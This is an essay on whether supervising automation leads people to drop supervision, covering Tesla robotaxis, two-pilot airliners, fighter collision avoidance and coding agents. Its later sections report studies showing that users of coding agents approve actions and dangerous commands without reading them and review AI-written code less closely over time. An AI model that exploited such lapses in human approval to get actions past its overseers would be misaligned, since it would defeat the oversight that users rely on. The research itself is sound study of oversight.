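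Tesla has repeatedly postponed unsupervised driving. Musk promised full autonomy by 2018, a million robotaxis by 2020 and unsupervised driving by June 2025. In April 2026 he guessed that it would reach customers' cars in the fourth quarter of that year. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, set a target of the second quarter of 2027. Even then, an owner's car would drive unsupervised only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate, as part of a fleet that Tesla manages.

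### Robotaxis with and without monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with ten to twelve cars and an employee in each. Electrek (2026) calls these Level 2 robotaxis because a person aboard was still supervising. By April 2026, Tesla had offered very few rides without an employee in the car, and on many of those, someone was watching from outside it. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors.

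That July, Tesla had told investors that its unsupervised cars had covered 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla decides which incidents count as notable. Because no one was supervising, the record reflects the cars' own driving. But by the 3/n rule, even a crash-free record of that length rules out only crash rates above about one per 127,000 miles, which is four times the American rate of police-reported crashes.

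The total had passed one million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin that day. By the end of the month the total was close to two million.

The table compares the two companies. Its mileage figures, except Tesla's total, come from *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). The data on Waymo's cities come from *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), and the data on its fleet from *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The data on Tesla's fleet come from *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari).

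| | Waymo | Tesla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American cities served | 15 | 6 metropolitan areas, one of them with safety drivers |
| Robotaxis | About 4,000 (October 2026) | More than 1,300 (December 2026) |
| Driverless miles per week | 3.9 million (average, April to June 2026) | 558,000 (best week up to mid-October 2026) |
| Driverless miles in total | 271 million (to June 2026) | Nearly 2 million (to September 2026) |
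| Active subscriptions to supervised driving | None | 1.74 million |

Waymo, which has no customers who supervise its automation, drives about seven times as far without a driver as Tesla, which has 1.74 million. But Tesla is catching up. In one October week its cars covered 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, more than Waymo's weekly average there in the spring.

On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out that this total may include miles with a monitor aboard. If it doesn't, Tesla's cars drove about eight million miles in nine weeks, or almost 900,000 a week. That pace seems possible at the rate the fleet has been growing, but it is well above the best week Tesla had reported by mid-October.

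Waymo built a large driverless service without first selling anyone a supervised car. Its lead over Tesla doesn't refute the on-ramp hypothesis, because Waymo started earlier, had Alphabet's money and concentrated on a few cities. Many of its passengers may also have learned to like automation in a Tesla.

A company can also move to cars without a supervising driver while most people remain unwilling to ride in them. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, or about one for every 110 residents, and those rides went to a minority who may each have taken several. The service needs permission from regulators and, eventually, enough passengers to fill its cars. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles that quarter without a rider. Hubbard offers several explanations, including that the fleet is growing faster than demand and that some of the driving is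 preparation for new areas.

Investors can keep such a service going before it covers its costs. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, along with other businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Its backers needed to believe that riders would come eventually, but the public didn't have to trust driverless cars already.

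### What held Tesla back

Tesla's customers wanted unsupervised software that it couldn't deliver, so their reluctance was not the obstacle. "When can we anticipate FSD unsupervised in customer cars?" was among the top questions that small shareholders submitted for the October earnings call. Tesla had also promised owners for years that their cars could earn them money as robotaxis. Dow (2026), in *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*, describes these owners as still waiting while Tesla looks for companies to buy fleets of Cybercabs.

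This willingness is also weak evidence for the on-ramp hypothesis. The earliest of these customers paid for full autonomy years before the software could drive in a city, so they accepted the idea before they had much automation to supervise.

Reliability explains the delay better. According to The Driven (2026), Musk conceded to investors in April 2026 that cars with an older computer, Hardware 3, can't drive unsupervised. Tesla had sold those cars on the promise that they would. Hardware 3 has an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor. Fortune reported that before the Austin launch, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, answered a question about risks by mentioning "a lot of edge cases that only happen very, very rarely". Lambert describes the robotaxis as operating in small zones, at low speeds and on few highways, which also suggests caution.

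Regulation matters most in California, where every car in Tesla's service still has a safety driver. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's unwillingness to share the data California requires from companies testing anything beyond Level 2. Waymo operates under the same state rules and completed 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September. Federal regulators have also sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets safety standards.

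But Texas restricts driverless cars much less, and Waymo was already carrying passengers in Austin with nobody at the wheel when Tesla arrived. Tesla still kept employees in most of its cars there for about a year. Neither the law nor a shortage of willing riders explains this. Tesla probably thought the cars weren't ready, or that the risk of being wrong was too great.

Liability and unreliable software are hard to separate as explanations, because liability makes unreliable software more expensive. When a supervised Tesla crashes, the company can point to the driver's duty to watch the road, but a robotaxi has no driver. Tesla's plan to admit customers' cars only to a fleet it runs would make sense if the company were worried about lawsuits, or if its software worked well only in familiar areas.

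### Selling supervision as a step towards autonomy

Tesla acts as if trying supervised driving wins people over. In March 2024, Musk told staff in North America to take buyers for a short ride with the software on before handing over a new car, and Tesla gave American owners a month's free trial. YipitData, which analyses consumer spending, estimated that only about 2 per cent of the owners in its sample who had the trial went on to buy or subscribe. The software was worse and more expensive then, and an owner might have liked it without thinking it was worth the money. Still, a large number of people tried supervised automation and most of them went back to driving.

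Subscriptions have since grown quickly. 苏 reports that 1.74 million were active in the third quarter of 2026, 67 per cent more than a year earlier, and that over three-quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America included one. This may be the big change in what people buy that the fifth premise requires, but some buyers may have subscribed only to get Autopilot's automatic steering, which Tesla stopped including with new cars in North America early in 2026. Subscribers are also buying a system they must watch, and the figures don't show how many expect to stop watching it.

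Tesla's management has good reason to keep selling its supervised system. One target in Musk's pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, is 10 million active subscriptions to that system, and another is a million robotaxis in operation. Supervised driving is therefore a business in itself as well as a step toward a robotaxi business. Customers who pay every month for software that might one day drive without supervision are valuable to Tesla even if it keeps postponing that change.

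If Tesla meets its 2027 date, owners who have supervised their cars for years will be able to let them drive unsupervised. The number who agree will be a poor measure of trust, because Tesla plans for owners to rent their cars out as taxis, and an owner could do that for the money but refuse to ride in the car herself.

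## Why airliners still carry two pilots

British law still requires at least two pilots on any public transport aircraft with an authorised weight above 5,700 kg, as Harris (2023) notes in *Single-pilot airline operations*, and European rules are similar. Pilots have supervised autopilots for far longer than drivers have, so if supervising a machine prepares people to let it work alone, pilotless airliners should have arrived before driverless taxis.

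### From five people to two

A long-haul airliner of the 1940s could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer, who looked after the engines and other systems. Better voice radio let the pilots do the radio operator's job, and navigation computers later replaced the navigator. Removing the flight engineer took longer and caused strikes. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes how this happened in the United States.

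| Year | Decision | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1948 | Aircraft over 80,000 pounds must carry a flight engineer | Civil Aeronautics Board, citing their size and complexity |
| 1965 | Crew size depends on workload instead of weight | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| 1967 | Two people can fly the Boeing 737 | FAA |
| 1970 | United must use three on its 737s | Federal arbitrators |
| 1971 | Aloha may use two on its 737s | A federal arbitrator, citing light traffic and fair weather |
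| 1979 | Wien may use two on its 737s | A presidential board, settling a strike |
| 1981 | Two can safely fly the DC-9-80 | A presidential task force |

In 1931 most American passenger planes had only one pilot, and crews grew before they shrank. Labour disputes affected crew size, as did technology. United was still flying its 737s with three-person crews 14 years after the FAA had approved crews of two. *Aviation's Safeguard*, by the American pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), gives some of the credit for the early three-person crews to the union's own policy.

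President Reagan set up the 1981 task force after a deal with the union that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Its three members had 120 days to decide whether the new jets needed a third person in the cockpit. The union argued that two pilots could become overloaded, and that a third person watching would help to avoid collisions. Supporters of two-person crews replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others. Their reply is similar to the failure-of-supervision argument, except that a two-person crew would still have two people watching.

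The task force sided unanimously with the smaller crew. US airlines made more than four million scheduled passenger flights in 1980 without a fatal accident, about 42 per cent of them in two-person aircraft. By the 3/n rule, those roughly 1.7 million two-person flights rule out a fatal accident rate above about one in 560,000. But three-person crews had no fatal accidents that year either, so the 1980 record couldn't show which crew size was safer. Over longer periods, the two sides disagreed about which accidents to blame on the crew. The task force did its own analysis and concluded that the record of two-person aircraft was at least as good.

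The industry accepted automation that removed three people from the cockpit, but each time two pilots went on supervising the machine that had taken over the job. Because no step left an airliner unsupervised, this history supports the on-ramp hypothesis less than it seems to.

The pilots' comments to the task force are more relevant. Pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while those used to two-person crews tended to think they were. Experience seems to have made pilots trust the crew size they knew. If so, pilots who have spent a career in two-person cockpits may be inclined to favor keeping the second pilot. But this evidence comes from conversations, and pilots in three-person crews also had colleagues' jobs to protect.

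### One pilot flying while the other sleeps

Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, which the industry calls extended minimum-crew operations. Travel Tomorrow reported that such flights could begin in 2027 or 2028. The change could reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, which now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns sleeping. Flying with a single pilot from take-off to landing might follow later.

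EASA commissioned research on whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on a large survey of pilots and on experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators, where one pilot flew alone for up to two and a half hours.

In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A colleague in the next seat would probably notice a pilot falling asleep. In a much older study, pilots simulated subtle incapacitation, and their colleagues took about 90 seconds on average to detect it. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect incapacitation as well as a human colleague.

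Waking the other pilot doesn't solve the problem immediately, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. The simulator experiment found no effect on how crews performed, but few people took part. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be worse, because at 35,000 feet the sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what is happening and put on an oxygen mask.

A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated emergency, the pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to and didn't correct the mistake until the other pilot came back and they reviewed the decision together. Toilet breaks are difficult to arrange too, since healthy pilots go on average a little more than two hours between visits.

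Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that the arrangement is as safe as normal operations, which is different from showing that it is dangerous. The study could not establish how well the manufacturers' planned systems would work, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of them. But in aviation the applicant has to prove that a new arrangement is safe, so a lack of proof is enough to stop it.

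The researchers also expected no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, says the purpose of the plan is to stretch those limits. If so, the manufacturers need regulators to agree both that one pilot can fly alone and that crews can work longer.

Airbus has presented the idea as a way to reduce fatigue. In *RCO Update*, an article for ALPA, Francis (2025) quotes a union lawyer's reply that other countries need better rest rules, "not fewer pilots". Fatigue is common. *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reports an ECA survey in which nearly 77 per cent of pilots said they had had microsleeps in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, and the ECA is campaigning on the issue, but even a much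 lower figure could be worrying.

After Google saw commuters napping in its cars, it decided to remove the driver. Pilots' unions argue for keeping a second alert pilot in the cockpit because people supervising automation can stop paying attention.

### The position in 2026

EASA has postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Meanwhile, it is concentrating on a "Smart Cockpit" that would lighten the crew's workload and monitor their alertness. The technology would first have to prove beneficial on ordinary two-pilot flights, and might later make new arrangements possible. In September 2026, EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

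Under EASA's plan, a period of supervised use could lead to less supervision. But the regulator would base that decision on safety data, whereas the hypothesis is that users come to trust automation more than the evidence warrants. The data could still mislead the regulator in the same way as Tesla's mileage figures, because a good safety record with two pilots is partly due to the pilots.

A pilots' union white paper hosted by Cleared to Dream estimates that crews have prevented accidents in about 50 million events, and that 99.9994 per cent of malfunctions end without an accident when pilots intervene. At least two pilots were on board each time, so we can't tell from these figures how well a single pilot would have managed.

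The unions have gained support. Francis reports that by late 2025, 190 members of the US House of Representatives and 35 senators had signed letters in favour of two-pilot crews, and that supporters of smaller crews made no formal proposal at that year's assembly of the UN's aviation agency. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign, bringing in cabin crew, air traffic controllers and ground staff (ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*).

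Regulators have even withdrawn permission for some single-pilot flights. For 40 years, an FAA exemption let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that would otherwise need two. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the agency ended the exemption in September 2026, affecting about 1,250 aircraft. The German report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread violations of the operating conditions. Other small jets, designed and approved for one pilot, can still fly with one. The FAA ended the exemption because of its record, despite 40 years of familiarity with it, which is some evidence against the fifth premise.

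### Why going from two to one is so hard

Losing the third crew member cost much less safety than losing the second would, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each pilot has a chance p of becoming incapacitated during a flight, and the pilots fall ill independently. With n pilots on board,

chance that nobody is left to fly = pⁿ

If p, the chance that a given pilot is incapacitated during a flight, were 1 in 100,000 and airlines made 30 million flights a year (both invented figures), the only pilot of a single-pilot airliner would be incapacitated on 300 flights a year. With two pilots, both would be incapacitated on the same flight about once in 330 years. A third pilot would reduce a risk that is already tiny. The real risk with two pilots is higher, because a loss of cabin pressure can incapacitate both at once.

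Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite American accident records from the 1980s that show the difference a second pilot makes. In all 51 cases in which a pilot on a scheduled airline flight became incapacitated, the other pilot recovered the aircraft. The 32 cases on charter flights and similar services led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

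Subtle incapacitation is far more common. Pilots surveyed for the EASA project reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or on about one ten-hour flight in 50. These reports probably include cases of severe tiredness.

A single-pilot airliner would therefore have to detect that its pilot was incapacitated, select an airport and land there. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that it must in practice be able to fly itself, with the pilot mainly making decisions when something unexpected happens. Airlines can't get used to single-pilot flights first and leave self-flying aircraft for later, because single-pilot flights already require most of the same technology. This may explain why crews stopped shrinking at two, whatever pilots or passengers think of automation.

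### Would passengers get on?

Public opinion seems to favour keeping both pilots. ALPA's *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* cites a poll in which 80 per cent of people wanted two pilots working together on the flight deck. The poll is weak evidence of what passengers would do, because it comes from a pilots' union campaigning to keep both, and people who prefer two pilots might still board a cheaper flight with one.

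The figure also can't show whether familiarity with autopilots changes people's minds. Passengers have depended on autopilots for decades, but they don't supervise them and usually can't tell when one is on, much like people who ride in a friend's Tesla without looking at the screen. The hypothesis is about people who watch a machine work, so it makes no clear prediction about passengers.

Researchers could use an inexpensive survey to test the effect of familiarity. They could tell a random half of a large sample how much of a normal flight the autopilot handles, then ask everyone whether they would board an airliner with two pilots, one or none at several ticket prices. Asking airline pilots the same questions would show whether people who supervise autopilots are more willing than passengers to fly with fewer pilots.

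Passengers' fears can't fully explain the second pilot. European rules require two pilots on all jets in commercial air transport, regardless of how many seats they have. That includes cargo jets, which have no passengers to reassure, although people on the ground have an interest in who is flying them.

### A system that overrides fighter pilots

Some aircraft already act without waiting for a pilot's approval. The US Air Force fitted its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which takes control and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground and the pilot has failed to act. This reverses the usual roles, since the system monitors the pilot.

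Fighter pilots spent years opposing a system that could overrule them. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from an Australian society of air accident investigators, describes "fierce resistance" to the system, which had been in development since at least 1983 and had four confirmed saves by 2017. The pilots were already used to autopilots, but this evidently did not make them welcome it.

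Lyons, Ho and colleagues, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied why the test pilots trusted the system. Their trust depended partly on the system not interfering when it wasn't needed, which matters to pilots who deliberately fly close to the ground. Trust also depended on the escape manoeuvre resembling one a pilot would choose, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) examined the system's history and its engineers' views, and attributed its success partly to engineers and test pilots having similar cultures. They thought its design and testing encouraged pilots to trust it about as much as it deserved.

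Test pilots are an unusual group, so researchers also studied pilots in ordinary squadrons. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined what operational fighter pilots based their trust on. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of a field study. The interviewers asked how the pilots' opinions had developed, how well they understood the system and what stories they had heard about it.

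These studies suggest that pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS because of evidence about that system rather than years of supervising other automation. But interviews can't rule out that this earlier experience also contributed, and the studies had no comparison group of pilots without autopilot experience. The Air Force also sent out a large survey asking for opinions on both Auto-GCAS and newer forms of autonomy (Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*). Comparing pilots' answers before and after they flew with Auto-GCAS would come close to directly testing the fourth premise.

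### The first emergency autoland

Garmin's emergency landing system was first used in a real emergency five years after it was certified. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. The system turned on automatically, selected an airport near Denver and landed the plane safely. According to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, both pilots were conscious and, though confused at first, decided to leave the system on and monitor it because conditions were complex.

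The first emergency use of a system designed to land without a pilot was therefore supervised. Two professional pilots chose to let it land when they could have taken the controls, which is still a striking case of acceptance. But it is only one event, and the pilots could have intervened until the end.

More than 1,700 aircraft in service have the system, according to King Air Magazine. Owners can want it without thinking it flies better than a pilot, because the alternative is a cockpit in which nobody can fly. For a passenger on a pilotless airliner, the alternative would be two healthy professional pilots. People's acceptance of automation in an emergency is therefore weak evidence that they would accept it on a normal flight.

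### Why cars went further

A car in trouble can usually stop at the side of the road, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches somewhere to land. That makes a driverless car easier to build and test. Waymo could start with a few cars in one suburb, but an airliner's first flight without a pilot would put a hundred or more passengers at risk.

The rules make this difference bigger. The FAA must approve a new aircraft design before it enters service, and the manufacturer has to show that the proposed crew can handle the workload. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla can sell a supervised system without first proving that drivers will supervise it well. Public accident investigations also make failures in aviation harder to overlook, while Tesla has been able to keep important details of fatal crashes secret. But the 1981 task force complained that aviation's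 safety data were scattered and incomplete.

Training affects the choice between helping human supervisors and removing them. Pilots monitor automation imperfectly and lose some of their skills, as the cockpit experiments showed, but they practise emergencies and have a colleague to check them, while most drivers have neither. A machine must therefore meet a higher standard to replace a good crew than to replace an untrained, distracted driver.

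Removing a pilot also saves less per passenger than removing a taxi driver. Suppose a pilot costs $300 an hour and a taxi driver $25 (again, invented figures). Removing one pilot from an aircraft with 150 passengers would save $2 per passenger per hour, compared with $25 for a lone taxi passenger. Across a large fleet, the airline's total saving would still be worth pursuing, which is presumably why manufacturers keep trying to remove the second pilot.

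The unions' influence is harder to judge. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, says that the push for a reduced-crew A350 stalled after "sustained advocacy", and the unions did lobby hard. But EASA's researchers found serious problems with incapacitation, sleep and cross-checking that would exist even if no union had lobbied. Union resistance delayed two-person crews on the 737 at some airlines for more than a decade but didn't prevent them. If manufacturers solved the technical problems, unions could probably delay single-pilot airliners too. For now, the safety evidence also supports the two-pilot rule that the unions are defending.

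## Whether users of AI assistants follow the same path

In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy compared AI assistants with the self-driving cars he used to work on. He led Tesla's AI effort until 2022, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025). His main idea was an "autonomy slider", which he illustrated with Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. A programmer can let Cursor finish a line, rewrite a selected passage, change a whole file, or make any changes it generates across the entire project. Autopilot had a slider too, he said, because it took over more of the driving during his five years at Tesla. He expected the slider to move toward more autonomy over about the next decade.

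Cursor users choose how much autonomy to give the AI for each task, whereas Tesla's engineers increased the car's autonomy by giving it more to do. The on-ramp hypothesis is true only if users themselves give the machine more autonomy because supervising it has made them trust it too much.

Karpathy himself once trusted a machine too quickly. In 2013, a friend took him for a half-hour ride around Palo Alto in a self-driving car. Nobody had to intervene, and he concluded that self-driving was imminent. If the car averaged 30 miles an hour, then by the 3/n rule the ride ruled out only failure rates above one every five miles. In a 2024 essay, he used self-driving as his case study for general AI. In his 2025 talk, he said that self-driving still wasn't fully solved and warned against calling 2025 "the year of agents". He advised programmers to give AI small pieces of work that a person can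 check quickly.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern explains the same shift without assuming that users' attitudes change. A tool AI gives answers for people to act on, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because people want results rather than advice. For example, people want to get to their destination, and directions are only a substitute for being taken there.

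Human supervision also slows the work down, and this matters more as the AI gets faster. If an AI takes 50 minutes to do a task and a person spends 10 minutes checking the result, removing the person saves a sixth of the total time. If a better AI takes 5 minutes and the check still takes 10, removing the person saves two-thirds.

Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first the humans chose most of the moves. Later they picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

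Gwern says that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, but the economic argument doesn't depend on this. Under the economic argument, people should delegate more whenever agents get better, even if they have never supervised one, whereas under the on-ramp hypothesis they should delegate more as they gain experience, even if the agent stays the same. Usefulness doesn't always lead to delegation, though. Airlines still keep the second pilot, even though removing that pilot would save money. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the change.

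### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Most of the evidence about agents comes from programmers, who adopted them first. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before each action. Users could also approve everything in advance, so they could run it as supervised automation or with almost no supervision.

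Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used it. Newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

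This could mean that oversight declines with experience, as the first premise implies. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that users change how they oversee the agent. In its view, new users approve every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the change less favorably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

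Users' reasons for interrupting Claude partly support each side. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Others came because Claude was slow or because users wanted to do the next step themselves. If this mix is the same for all users, such corrections rose from under 2 per cent of turns to about 3 per cent, but they replaced a check on every action. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

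The rise in automatic approval has other possible causes. People who disliked Claude Code presumably stopped long before their 750th session, so the experienced group contains more enthusiasts. Some users may have discovered a setting they would have preferred from the first day. To choose between the two readings, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions each group failed to stop.

### Approving without reading

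Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to take a single action, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposed. The high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that users approve requests without checking them, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would still approve 99.9 per cent. The rejection rate for plans suggests that users still read what they think is worth reading, as Moray would expect of a sensible operator.

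A better test uses a request that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) caught it. The share was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Losing a file there would not have hurt them, so they had little reason to read each request closely. They did know that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Developers probably do better when their own work is at risk, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of the dangerous ones.

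The decline is weaker evidence for the first premise than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. A decline within one session could also be a vigilance decrement, which would wear off by the next day.

The programmer Willison (2026) says in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the study, that "confirmation fatigue is real". By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had already acted on it by either switching the requests off at some point or clicking "don't ask again" for commands. The company then made automated checking the default, which is the argument that human supervision fails, applied to software.

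People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check what it does while writing that code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67 per cent did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

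For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants. Clicking to approve is therefore a measure of reliance, and users can do it even if they don't trust the agent.

### Reviewing agents' code for seven months

The closest equivalent to the month-long driving studies is *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Over seven months in 2025, the study followed 400 people who reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by AI agents. It compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

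| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the same projects, approval of code written by humans fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. By June, agents' code was approved about ten percentage points more often than humans' code. The typical size of the agents' pull requests stayed the same.

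Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good, had too much to review, or stopped looking closely. They favour the last, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has nothing to comment on, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if everyone read as carefully as before.

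Better code is a serious alternative explanation, because companies updated the agents during 2025 and the study did not measure code quality. The researchers tried to rule this out by showing that approval tracked the number of reviews a person had done rather than the date. But for any one reviewer both increase together, and half of the reviewers had done no more than 17 reviews, so the two are hard to separate. Even in the last tenth of reviews, fewer than half ended in approval, which is well short of automatic approval.

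Despite its title, the study did not test for habituation in the strict sense, because the researchers didn't check whether scrutiny returned after a break.

### Relying more without trusting more

People who use agents more also trust them more. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) surveyed 242 practitioners, of whom 171 used coding agents. Sixty-eight per cent of the users agreed that the more experience they gained, the more of their work they would let AI do. Across the whole sample, use and trust correlated at 0.58. But one of the four questions in the trust score was the question about experience, which makes a correlation more likely. The survey also asked people only once, so perhaps those who already trusted agents used them more.

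Studies that question the same people repeatedly have mixed results. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful over successive sessions. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people worked through seven tasks, and the odds that they would choose to delegate more rose by 22 per cent with each task. By the last task, the odds were about 3.3 times as high as at the first (1.22 to the sixth power). Their trust showed no such trend. They may have delegated more because they were tired or had learned how the task worked.

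Chess students with on-demand AI help used it more and more, even though they knew they were relying on it too much. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week training programme with over 200 students. All of them received AI tips at key moments, and a randomly chosen group could also ask for help whenever they liked. That group asked about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last. Their performance improved by 30 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the others.

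The students' reliance on the chess program does not fit the proposed causal sequence, in which people rely on a machine because they overestimate it. The students had good reason to trust the program's moves. Their mistake was asking for help with problems they could have solved with some effort, because asking was easier. People could hand their work to an AI agent for the same reason.

Opinions of AI tools have fallen as use has grown. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) cites a large 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. About 60 per cent of developers viewed AI tools favourably, down from over 70 per cent in earlier years, and more distrusted the tools' accuracy than trusted it. In the same survey, 31 per cent used agents. Wu and colleagues note that a smaller follow-up put that figure at 59 per cent by April 2026.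 The samples differ, but the increase is hard to attribute to growing trust unless opinion recovered very quickly.

Usefulness explains people's continued use of AI assistants more simply than trust does. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in three countries who used chatbots every day. The participants linked their continued use to being able to do more, and the researchers concluded that theories based on trust can't fully explain why they kept using chatbots.

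Supervising is also tiring, and a developer might stop simply because she is worn out. Vella and Blincoe questioned 95 software engineers twice, six months apart, and found that their work had shifted from writing code towards checking it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent of developers said agents reduced their workload, yet 63 per cent found at least five of ten supervision activities very demanding.

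### Is the trust excessive?

The third premise has some support in computer security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) argues that developers have little evidence that AI assistants write secure code, but trust them anyway. Wu and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

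Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tested whether better AI makes people careless. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI. Waymo's Krafcik had predicted a similar effect in drivers. In the 1992 flight-simulator experiment, however, people supervised a good computer and a mediocre one equally badly. Perhaps the recruiters could more easily tell how good their AI was.

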